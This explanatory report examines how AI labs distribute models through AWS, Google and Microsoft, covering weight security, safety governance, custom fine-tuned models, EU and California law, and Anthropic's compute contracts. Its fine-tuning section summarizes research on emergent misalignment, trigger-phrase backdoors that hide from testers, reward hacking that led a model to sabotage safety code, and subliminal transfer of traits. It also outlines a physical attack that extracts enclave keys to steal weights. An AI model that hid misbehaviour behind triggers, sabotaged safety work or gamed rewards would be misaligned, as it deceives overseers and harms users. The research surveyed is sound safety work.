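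Customers who want a restricted OpenAI model on AWS need two approvals. AWS tells them to enrol with OpenAI first and then request access through their AWS account team. OpenAI decides who may use the model, while AWS controls the machines and keeps whatever records exist. Since OpenAI can't read the traffic afterwards, it has to rely on its enrolment check for much of the protection that monitoring provides in a direct sale. At enrolment, OpenAI can confirm that a customer is a bank, but it can't detect whether someone later steals the bank's access keys or an employee uses the model against another company's systems.

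OpenAI also wants these models to spread. Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026) reports that OpenAI is offering AWS customers in essential services $50,000 each in credits, up to a total of $25 million, enough for 500 organisations. JPMorgan Chase already uses the models to attack its own systems in search of weaknesses. Wider access helps defenders, because attackers will eventually get comparable tools. But OpenAI decides who is eligible and earns more from each customer it accepts, so it has a reason to be lenient.

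### Where the weights are and who could copy them

The controls described so far apply only to people who use a model through the service. Someone who copied the weights could run the model elsewhere without a classifier, a retention rule or an account that could be suspended.

Selling through clouds multiplies the places where that could happen, because AWS keeps each lab's models in a separate account in every region where it offers them, and Google and Microsoft have copies as well. Microsoft also holds OpenAI's models under its licence. AWS describes Bedrock as a "zero operator access" service, meaning that its operators can't reach customers' data apart from the misuse checks. That promise covers prompts and answers, but the Bedrock team still operates the accounts that contain the weights.

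Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip needs them in readable form to calculate with them. Confidential computing tries to protect them at that stage too. It works roughly like this:

1. The lab encrypts the weights before delivery and keeps the key.
2. The cloud company starts a protected area on a chip, which holds a secret key that its manufacturer put there.
3. The chip produces a signed statement of exactly which software is running in the protected area, a step called attestation.
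4. The lab's computer checks the statement and releases the key only if the software is the approved version.
5. The protected area decrypts the weights and encrypts whatever it writes to memory outside it.

An administrator who logs into the machine, or copies its memory with software, then gets only scrambled data. But the protection depends on who controls the fourth step. If the cloud company's computers release the key, the system protects against outsiders and individual employees but not against the cloud company itself.

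Physical attacks are harder to prevent. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a processor and its memory to record the data they exchange. They built the device for less than $1,000 and used it to extract secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with such a key can forge the signed statement and get the lab's computer to release the weights. The attacker has to open the machine, which is easier for the company that owns the building than for an outsider.

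Confidential computing does nothing about harmful requests from approved customers, and it can't force a cloud company to keep a model running or shut one down.

### Whether Anthropic's promises cover its suppliers' staff

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they are meant to make the models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to prevent theft of the weights. The details came from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. In that policy, Anthropic promised to make itself "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and included corporate espionage teams in its list of attackers.

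On 18 November 2025, the day Anthropic announced that it would sell Claude through Microsoft, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). He argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise to resist corporate espionage teams. He reasoned that Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that a senior executive at one of these companies could give a corporate espionage team physical access to the machines. A competent team with such access, he argued, could extract the weights.

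Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and about a 50% chance that one of them had a team able to do it. He objected that Anthropic's practice didn't match its written promise, but he did not call its choice especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, with no exceptions for clouds. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, argued instead that Habryka's scenario was out of scope because an update from 14 May 2025 had excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard. He also doubted that any of these companies employed people to steal from their partners. At the current level of AI ability, he was mainly worried about individuals and small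 groups of terrorists, and thought that security against opportunistic theft was enough to contain that threat.

The argument then became about what "insider" meant. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as one who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Read literally, this covers some data centre staff at Amazon or Google. Habryka replied that people normally use "insider" for a company's own employees and contractors, and estimated that the wider reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise instead of 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed the size of the group. He later explained that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, and that the promise did cover partners' employees who had only physical access to the machines. He believed Anthropic was well protected against them. Habryka still doubted that, so the dispute ended on how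 hard it would be for a cloud company's own staff to extract the weights, which outsiders can't check.

Habryka has the better case on the wording. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the May 2025 change by referring to "the relatively small number of employees" capable of stealing a model, and few readers would take that to include Amazon's executives. But Karnofsky is more convincing about the danger, because the cloud company already earns money from the model legally, and if it were caught stealing weights it would risk a business worth far more to it than a copy of one model.

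Karnofsky had promised to argue for a clarification in the next version. The February 2026 rewrite instead made the whole policy less specific. Anthropic now commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, and has stopped defining future safety levels by lists of required controls, which it found too rigid. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft", which is close to Karnofsky's view of what the threat requires.

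The recommendations are much stricter for AI that could automate research. At that level, Anthropic wants developers to show that even insiders with the greatest possible access could not do catastrophic harm. Companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not count as threats to one another's weights. Under such a regime, Google could host a rival's most dangerous model without counting as an attacker. But Anthropic presents these as recommendations for the industry and has not committed to follow them alone. It does require one of its officers to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

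### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new OpenAI models before release.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before the board had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied having used any OpenAI model there, but then told the newspaper that Bing had mixed in some results from the early version. Microsoft confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand and said the board later approved the early version.

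OpenAI's directors learned about the test by accident, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and mentioned it, according to an excerpt from Keach Hagey's biography of Altman that The Wall Street Journal published in March 2025. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors that the joint board had approved three disputed additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents, she found approval for only one.

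The joint board therefore had two weaknesses. Microsoft could run the model on its own machines, so it could start a test without the joint board's approval. OpenAI's directors, who were responsible for the company's safety mission, had no independent way to find out that the review had not happened. A technical lock, such as OpenAI keeping the decryption key until the joint board approved the test, would have dealt with the first weakness. A rule that the joint board send its decisions straight to the directors would have been enough to fix the second.

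The known test was small and apparently did no serious harm, so the board may still have been useful for full releases. OpenAI's five-part package with Amazon in February 2026 included no comparable joint body. After OpenAI delivers a model, AWS decides when to offer it on Bedrock, and neither company has described a shared safety review before AWS offers it.

### Clouds as enforcers for governments

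Some researchers want governments to regulate AI through cloud companies, because those companies run the machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and co-authors, suggests that cloud companies could keep AI systems and data centres secure, keep records that governments can use, verify what customers are doing, and enforce the rules by cutting off customers who break them.

Much of this would not require reading anyone's data. A cloud company already knows how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and roughly how the chips communicate with one another. Heim and co-authors argue that this is enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to estimate how much computing a job has used. Suppose a customer rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically uses perhaps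 40% of that. The total is

40,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, so the cloud company could have recognised from its billing records that this customer had exceeded it.

The method works much less well for models already in use. An agent that breaks into a company's network may use no more computing power than one that sorts out disputed deliveries, so a cloud company can't tell them apart from their bills. To enforce rules about what agents do, cloud companies would have to look at prompts and outputs, which revives the conflict over zero retention. Heim and co-authors themselves call balancing confidentiality with risk reduction a critical challenge.

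Developers could also avoid the checks by splitting a training run between several clouds, buying their own chips or renting from a provider in another country, which is why the proposal depends on international agreement. A fixed threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power.

The cloud companies' conflicts of interest are a more serious problem. Google, which trains Gemini, would have to report on the training runs of Anthropic and OpenAI, and would learn the size and timing of its rivals' largest projects. Amazon might have to cut off a lab in which it has invested billions. A government could reduce the first risk by having the labs report directly and asking the cloud companies only to confirm the figures. It would have to order the suspension itself, rather than leave the decision to the cloud company, to reduce the second.

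Little of this has become law. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would also require the companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers. President Trump revoked Biden's order a year later, and the department had not finished the rule by the end of 2025. The identity checks could still go ahead, because they rest mainly on an earlier order from January 2021.

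In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to vet customers who rented enough computing power to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers. They must publish their safety policies and report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or notify an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The EU's AI Act similarly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

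These laws require the company that trained the model to report incidents. On Bedrock, that company can't see the prompts, the logs or the agent's memory. If AWS suspended a customer for using a model in an attack and didn't tell the lab, the lab might never discover the incident, so its 15-day reporting period might never start.

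## Custom models for large customers

A custom model is a version of a lab's model further trained for one customer. The customer may do some of that training itself, which makes laws such as SB 53 and the AI Act harder to apply than when one company does all the training. Further training can also undo part of the lab's safety work, so someone has to test the model again.

### What makes a model custom

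Suppose a retailer wants an assistant that knows its catalogue and writes in its house style. The cheapest method is prompting, in which the retailer writes standing instructions that the model receives with every request. The retailer can also have software search its documents, such as the catalogue, for passages relevant to each question and add them to the prompt. Neither method changes the model's weights, so if the retailer deletes its instructions and documents, it has the lab's ordinary model again.

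Fine-tuning does change the model's weights. The retailer supplies example questions with good answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. Labs and cloud providers sell fine-tuning as a self-service product. OpenAI, for instance, began offering it for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023.

Many of these services leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter. A model stores its weights in large tables. A table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter represents the change to that table as the product of two narrow tables, 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000. Together they hold 320,000 numbers, or 0.32% of the original. The provider can keep one copy of the base model and load a different adapter for each customer.

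A custom-model contract allows much deeper changes than self-service customization because the lab's own staff take part. The two companies can negotiate the training data, the method, the safeguards and where the model runs. The resulting model may still be technically no different from one that a customer made through self-service.

In distillation, a company trains a smaller model with its own weights on a larger model's outputs, leaving the larger model unchanged. A company can also customize a model during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, when the model learns from a huge body of general text. Amazon began selling this in December 2025 with Nova Forge, which gives customers partly trained versions of Amazon's Nova models and lets them mix their own data with Amazon's for the remaining stages.

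| Method | Change to the weights | Who usually holds the result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | The lab or cloud |
| Adding documents | None | The lab or cloud, while the customer controls the documents |
| Public fine-tuning service | A small adapter, or adjustments to the existing weights | The lab or cloud |
| Custom model under contract | As much as the companies agree | Depends on the contract |
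| Distillation | A new, smaller set of weights | The company that trained the smaller model |
| Change during pre-training | Potentially every weight | The cloud, in the case of Nova Forge |

If a lab discovers a serious fault in its base model, it can withdraw the model, which also stops every adapter that depends on it. The lab has no such control over a distilled model on another company's machines, even if the fault carried over from the base.

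### OpenAI's models for Amazon

The custom models in the February 2026 package are still mostly a plan. OpenAI and Amazon did not say in their announcement which products would use them. Amazon listed "customization" among its forward-looking statements, which are claims about the future that a company warns investors may turn out differently.

Press reports from before the deal were more specific. Siegler quotes a report by The Information on talks about an agreement that could require OpenAI to assign researchers and engineers to work on models for Amazon's products, such as the Alexa voice assistant. Both companies might have to adjust the models to answer customers the way Amazon wanted. Keegan's *OpenAI may need to IPO or achieve AGI* also mentions Alexa. These reports described negotiations, and the final announcement did not link the custom models to Alexa or mention a team of OpenAI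 staff.

It isn't publicly clear whether Amazon has shipped anything built on a custom OpenAI model. When OpenAI reviewed the partnership on 1 December, it mentioned that AWS engineers use Codex to build internal tools, but Codex is a standard product.

Amazon had a good reason to want these models. Peter DeSantis, its head of AI, admitted in June that its models "haven't been at the frontier" and said he hoped to close the gap within a year (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). In December Amazon introduced Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion weights for software engineering and agents. Amazon reported that Ergo came first or second on several benchmarks, but it chose which results to share. If Ergo is good enough for Amazon's own products, the company will need OpenAI's custom models less and can bargain harder over them.

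### Google's technology in Apple's models

Apple's deal with Google is much further along. On 12 January 2026, Google (2026) and Apple announced a multi-year collaboration under which the next Apple Foundation Models would be "based on" Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year for a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion weights. The joint statement did not include the price or the model's size.

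In June Apple presented five models, "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two, with 3 billion and 20 billion weights, run on users' devices, and two run on servers with Apple's own chips. The fifth and most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and agents' use of tools, and runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) notes that by October Apple had released macOS 27 and users were sharing a tool that deletes Apple's AI models from their Macs.

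It is harder to determine how much of Gemini these models contain. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice-president for AI, said Apple had trained four of the five on proprietary data and refined them with outputs from Gemini. MacRumors concluded that Google's contribution was distillation, which is probably right for those four. Subramanya said only that the quality of the fifth, Cloud Pro, was "similar to Gemini frontier models". Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said Apple used none of the models Google deploys to its customers, but Google could still have made a version for Apple alone. Apple also says all its models shared "a common initial foundation" before they specialised, but does not say who trained it.

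How much Apple's model inherits from Gemini depends on how it was trained. A model that learned from Gemini only through its answers may share some of Gemini's habits, but Apple chose the rest of its training. A model that started from Gemini's weights would inherit much more, including any effects of Google's safety training.

Google also has more practical control over some of the models than others. It can't withdraw a model that is already on people's phones. Cloud Pro depends on Google's data centres, so Google could in principle stop supplying the chips. However, Apple had the system configured so that the chips' operator can't read what users send.

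### Training services for everyone else

Smaller companies have several ways to make their own variants. In April 2024 AWS introduced a service that lets customers upload models they have fine-tuned elsewhere, provided the models use an open architecture (CIO Dive, 2024). Customers can also fine-tune some closed models. OpenAI has sold this service since 2021, when it opened fine-tuning for GPT-3, AWS began offering it for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in 2024, and Nova Forge customers can train closed Nova models from an early stage. Herrera (2026) is therefore too sweeping in *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* when he contrasts Ergo with closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, which he writes other companies can't fine-tune.

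Customers of a closed model train it on the provider's terms and don't receive the weights. But Ergo's weights are open, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, invited companies to "Fine-tune it, modify it, and build it into your commercial products". Amazon can't recall the variants that companies make on their own machines.

Labs also make variants for groups of customers. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies that refuse less often when they work with classified information. The agencies had asked for weaker refusals, but fine-tuning can also weaken them unintentionally.

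### How further training weakens safeguards

A model refuses dangerous requests mainly because the lab trained it to. Fine-tuning changes the weights that hold the effects of that training. Ordinary fine-tuning measures only how closely the model's answers match the customer's examples, so nothing in the calculation preserves the model's refusals.

In October 2023, Qi and co-authors showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, then gave it 330 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost under $0.20, raised the share of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. Fine-tuning on a widely used set of ordinary instructions raised it from about 5% to about 32%. Mixing safety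 examples into the training data reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it.

These models are old, and providers have since added checks on training data, so the rates are a poor guide to today's services. The result for ordinary instructions still matters more to honest customers, because such data contains no harmful examples to filter out.

Betley and co-authors reported a stranger effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them, then asked it open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example arguing that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions, so the 20% figure partly reflects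 the choice of questions.

The flawed code alone didn't cause the change. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the model learned to write the same code without becoming misaligned elsewhere. The original examples probably taught the model to act like an assistant that secretly harms its users.

In another version, the assistant wrote flawed code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The trained model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and almost never when it was absent, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have passed the model.

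Later work made the effect easier to produce. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Turner, Soligo and co-authors, used sets of roughly 6,000 to 7,000 examples of bad medical, financial or sporting advice. The trained models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. In January 2026 Betley and co-authors published an extended version of their study in Nature, which reported misaligned answers as often as 50% of the time in some models. *Assessing Domain-Level Susceptibility to Emergent Misalignment from Narrow Finetuning* (2026) compared the effects of training on 11 subjects, using GPT-4o-mini and a small Qwen model. Rates ranged from 0% after training on wrong answers to mathematics problems to nearly 88% after training on gory film trivia. So a customer can't judge the danger only from how many of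 its examples are wrong.

Soligo, Turner and co-authors offer an explanation in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). They could train a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned to behave badly in general. This was simpler to learn than the narrow behaviour, in the sense that it fitted the examples with a smaller change to the weights and was more stable.

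These experiments, however, used deliberately bad data, which a retailer would be unlikely to choose. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) reports tests on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. Broad misalignment appeared only when between a quarter and three quarters of the data was wrong, depending on the subject, and training on a few hundred good examples could reverse it. A company with reasonably clean data is therefore unlikely to produce an openly hostile assistant by accident.

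Unwanted behaviour is harder to prevent when a model is trained by reward. Suppose Amazon trained a shopping assistant on whether customers bought something. The assistant might discover that exaggerating discounts increases sales, and the training would then reinforce misleading customers even though no example taught it to. MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic studied a comparable case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). A model learned to cheat on programming tests and afterwards tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

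Distillation has a related problem. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and co-authors trained one model on number sequences generated by a second, and it picked up the second model's preferences, although the numbers had no visible connection with them. Misalignment could pass between models in the same way. The effect depended on both models starting from the same or very similar weights, so it would matter more for Apple if its models began as a version of Gemini than if Apple had pre-trained them from scratch.

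### Whether the lab's safety tests still apply

Labs test what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well the safeguards around it work. Further training affects each of these results differently.

Test results about dangerous abilities carry over best to custom models. Labs often run these tests on versions that don't refuse requests, to find out the worst the model could do. If such a version can't give useful help with a biological weapon, fine-tuning it on 10,000 shopping conversations won't change that, but training it on specialised biology data might. OpenAI tested for this risk before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and reported that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. A lab that sells fine-tuning of a closed model could run a similar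 test on the kinds of training it plans to allow.

The original model's results on refusals, honesty and tool use are a poor guide to a custom version, since a small amount of training can change all three. Changing the main model doesn't affect separate classifiers that read prompts and answers, but these protect users only if the customer's product still includes them.

On public services, the provider usually does the retesting. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-4o in August 2024, it said it continuously ran automated safety tests on customers' versions. Microsoft tests fine-tuned OpenAI models on Azure before a customer can deploy them and blocks those that produce too much harmful content. Automated tests are good at finding a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests, but they would probably miss one that misbehaves only after a particular phrase or only in long tasks with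 tools.

Apple tests its own models. It describes further safety training in many languages, separate guardrail models for different languages, and attempts by native speakers to provoke harmful answers. It gave detailed quality scores, such as users' preference for the new dictation, but no safety scores, and promised a technical report later. OpenAI and Amazon haven't announced which of them would test a custom model before Amazon put it in a product.

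The size of a test limits what it can show. Suppose Amazon asks a variant 100 questions and gets no bad answers. If the true rate of bad answers were 3%, the chance of 100 good ones in a row would be

0.97^100 ≈ 4.8%.

Amazon could then be fairly confident that the rate is below 3%, but an assistant with a million conversations a day could give nearly 30,000 bad answers daily. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, Amazon would need about 30,000 test questions without a single bad answer. Both estimates assume that the test questions resemble what customers actually ask.

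System cards, the safety reports that labs publish with new models, rarely give much information about private variants. A card describes the model the lab tested, though labs sometimes extend one to a version of their own. OpenAI, for example, published an addendum to its GPT-5 card for GPT-5-Codex, which it had trained further for programming. For Claude Gov, a more typical case, Anthropic wrote that the models had gone through the same safety testing as its others, but its announcement gave no separate results. If a customer trains a model further after delivery, the lab's card becomes even less informative, and customers don't usually publish cards themselves.

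### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is one that can do a wide range of tasks. The provider is the company that develops such a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. As Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out, the Act doesn't settle who is responsible after somebody fine-tunes the model, so the Commission addressed this in guidelines in July 2025.

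Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. As an indicative threshold, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power that trained the original.

A numerical case shows how high that threshold is. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token. A model with 400 billion weights that learns from 50 trillion tokens needs about

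6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

One third of this is 4 × 10^25. Suppose Amazon fine-tunes the model on 10 billion tokens of shopping conversations, a very large set for the purpose. That takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 2.4 × 10^22 operations,

which is about 1,700 times too little to make Amazon the provider. A thousand H100s, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would finish the job in about 17 hours. They would have to run for more than three years to reach the threshold.

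If each of the 6,000 examples in the insecure-code experiment had 500 tokens, the same training on this model would take about 7 × 10^18 operations, less than a five-millionth of the threshold. The Commission justifies its threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. But OpenAI probably didn't foresee the effect of those 6,000 examples either. Although computing power is a reasonable measure of how much new ability a company has added, it is a bad measure of how much safety training the company has undone.

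The threshold is practical because a modifier can calculate it in advance and it spares thousands of small companies from duties they could not fulfil. The European Commission expects few modifications to reach it now and may change its approach as customers use more computing power. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that a small but dangerous modification had significantly changed the model's systemic risk.

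A modifier that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it has to use a fixed threshold. For models with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. In the example, that is a twelfth of the normal threshold, and the thousand H100s would reach it in about 96 days. A lab that keeps its training figures secret can therefore cause its largest customers to become providers sooner.

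The threshold applies only to a separate company that isn't acting for the original provider. If OpenAI itself does the extra training for Amazon, the result remains part of the original model's lifecycle and never counts as a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). OpenAI would stay responsible, though it could still be argued that Amazon is a provider too. In another example in the guidelines, a company becomes the provider when it puts a model on the market that another company developed for it. That example fits a model made from scratch better than a fine-tuned version of one that OpenAI already sells. It could fit Apple, which markets its models under its own name, however much of the work Google did.

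The February announcement describes a harder case, in which Amazon's teams tailor a model that OpenAI has already adapted. The European Commission considers control over the weights an important factor in deciding who modified a model, including when a customer fine-tunes it through an API. If OpenAI keeps control of the weights, it may count as the modifier even though Amazon chose the data. OpenAI would then be responsible for behaviour the model learned from conversations that OpenAI might never have read.

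A modifier of an ordinary model that does cross the threshold only has to document its changes, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it added. A modified version of a model with systemic risk counts as having systemic risk too. Its new provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

Below the threshold, Amazon would still be responsible for the product built around the model, which is an "AI system" under the Act. For most shopping assistants, this would require little more than telling people that they are talking to an AI. A company that customised a model to rank job applicants would have much heavier duties, though these don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

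Which regulator supervises an AI system can also depend on who supplies its model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that since July 2026 the Commission's AI Office alone supervises systems whose model comes from the same provider or group. An Alexa built on Amazon's Nova would fall under the AI Office. If Amazon switched to a custom OpenAI model, national authorities would normally supervise Alexa, while the AI Office would still supervise OpenAI's model. A fault that came partly from the model and partly from Amazon's changes would then concern two regulators.

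The July 2026 amendment postponed some of the Act's other rules, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that it did not change the duties on general-purpose models or their enforcement date. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

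### The California comparison

SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a fixed threshold. It covers "frontier developers", which are companies that have used, or plan to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning they do themselves. In the numerical example, the lab is covered because it used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Amazon's 2.4 × 10^22 operations would not make it the frontier developer of the custom version, although it might be covered for its own models.

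The two laws can therefore classify the same customer differently. A company that spent 5 × 10^25 operations modifying the lab's model would exceed one third of the original model's compute and become a provider in the EU, but it would reach only half of California's threshold.

California does have a rule that covers smaller changes by the original lab. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. Making a model available to another company counts as deployment, so the rule could apply when OpenAI delivers a custom model to Amazon. But the law doesn't define a substantial modification, and OpenAI could reasonably decide that 17 hours of fine-tuning isn't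 one. If Amazon's own teams did the training after delivery, the rule wouldn't require either company to publish a report on the version customers use.

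## Spending commitments and investments paid in stages

Anthropic had to disclose how it pays for computing power and on what terms its suppliers invest in it before it could sell shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders know much less about its contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in computing contracts signed by OpenAI and $671.5 billion signed by Anthropic, all at face value. It classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's total as non-cancellable. OpenAI and its suppliers have not disclosed how most of OpenAI's contracts can end.

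### Minimum payments to the clouds

A minimum spending commitment, also called take-or-pay, is a promise to pay a supplier a fixed sum whether or not the customer uses the capacity. Anthropic has made such commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, totaling $276.2 billion. Its contracts with SpaceX set a maximum instead.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
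| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a similar breach by Microsoft, or for blocks of capacity it hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | With 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

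The minimums come from the version of the prospectus Anthropic filed on 2 November, as summarised in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). A week earlier, Google's minimum was about $114.5 billion, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Google and Anthropic kept amending their contract through October, which probably explains the increase. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the same figures for Google and Amazon, taken from the 10 November version. Microsoft's minimum is about 50% more than the $30 billion Anthropic announced in November 2025.

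A material breach is a serious failure to do what the contract requires. A drop in demand for Claude isn't a breach, so Anthropic can't leave these contracts just because it ordered too much. Microsoft's contract also lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. That could matter in practice, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late.

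These three contracts make up about 31% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure. That total excludes a further purchase of TPUs, Google's AI chips, for 2028 to 2031. Anthropic expects that purchase to cost $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on delivery, prices and how it uses the chips.

Anthropic can afford the next payments. It owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months from 30 September 2026, and on that date it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its share sales in November raised about $117.6 billion more before fees. Together, these funds would cover more than three years of payments at the same rate without any revenue. However, Anthropic also has salaries and other costs to pay, and most of the $895.4 billion falls due later.

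### What happens if Anthropic uses less

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Accountants call this a true-up. Spread evenly over the contract, Google's minimum is about $16.5 billion a year. Suppose sales of Claude disappoint and Anthropic uses only $12 billion of Google's capacity in one year. If the contract set a separate minimum for each year, Anthropic would owe

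$16.5 billion − $12 billion = $4.5 billion

on top of its ordinary bill of $12 billion. Every dollar's worth of capacity it used would have cost it about $1.38.

How much Anthropic pays depends heavily on the period each minimum covers. Suppose demand recovers and Anthropic uses $21 billion of capacity the next year. With separate annual minimums, it would pay $37.5 billion over the two years, $16.5 billion in the first and $21 billion in the second. If the companies counted the two years together, its use would total $33 billion, twice the annual average, and it would owe nothing extra.

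Until Anthropic reaches its minimum spending commitment, using more capacity doesn't increase the total it has to pay. A lab in that position would probably use otherwise idle chips for research.

### SpaceX's cancellable capacity

Cancellable capacity is computing power that a customer can stop renting after giving notice, without paying for the rest of the term. Anthropic rents such capacity from SpaceX in Memphis, Tennessee. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, puts Anthropic's bill at about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026.

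The contracts have initial periods, ending in January and March 2027, during which neither company can cancel. After that, Anthropic's firm obligation at any time is roughly three months' rent:

3 × $3.1 billion = $9.3 billion,

or about 8% of the $120.5 billion maximum. Adding that maximum to the three clouds' minimums, as some totals do, therefore exaggerates what Anthropic has to pay.

SpaceX has the same right to cancel. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture investor, argued in November that SpaceX could end the contracts if computing power became scarce and offer new ones at two or three times the price, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). He expected scarcity because newly elected Democratic governors might remove tax breaks for data centres and slow their construction. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that the clause could also hurt SpaceX, which would earn less if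 computing power became plentiful and cheap.

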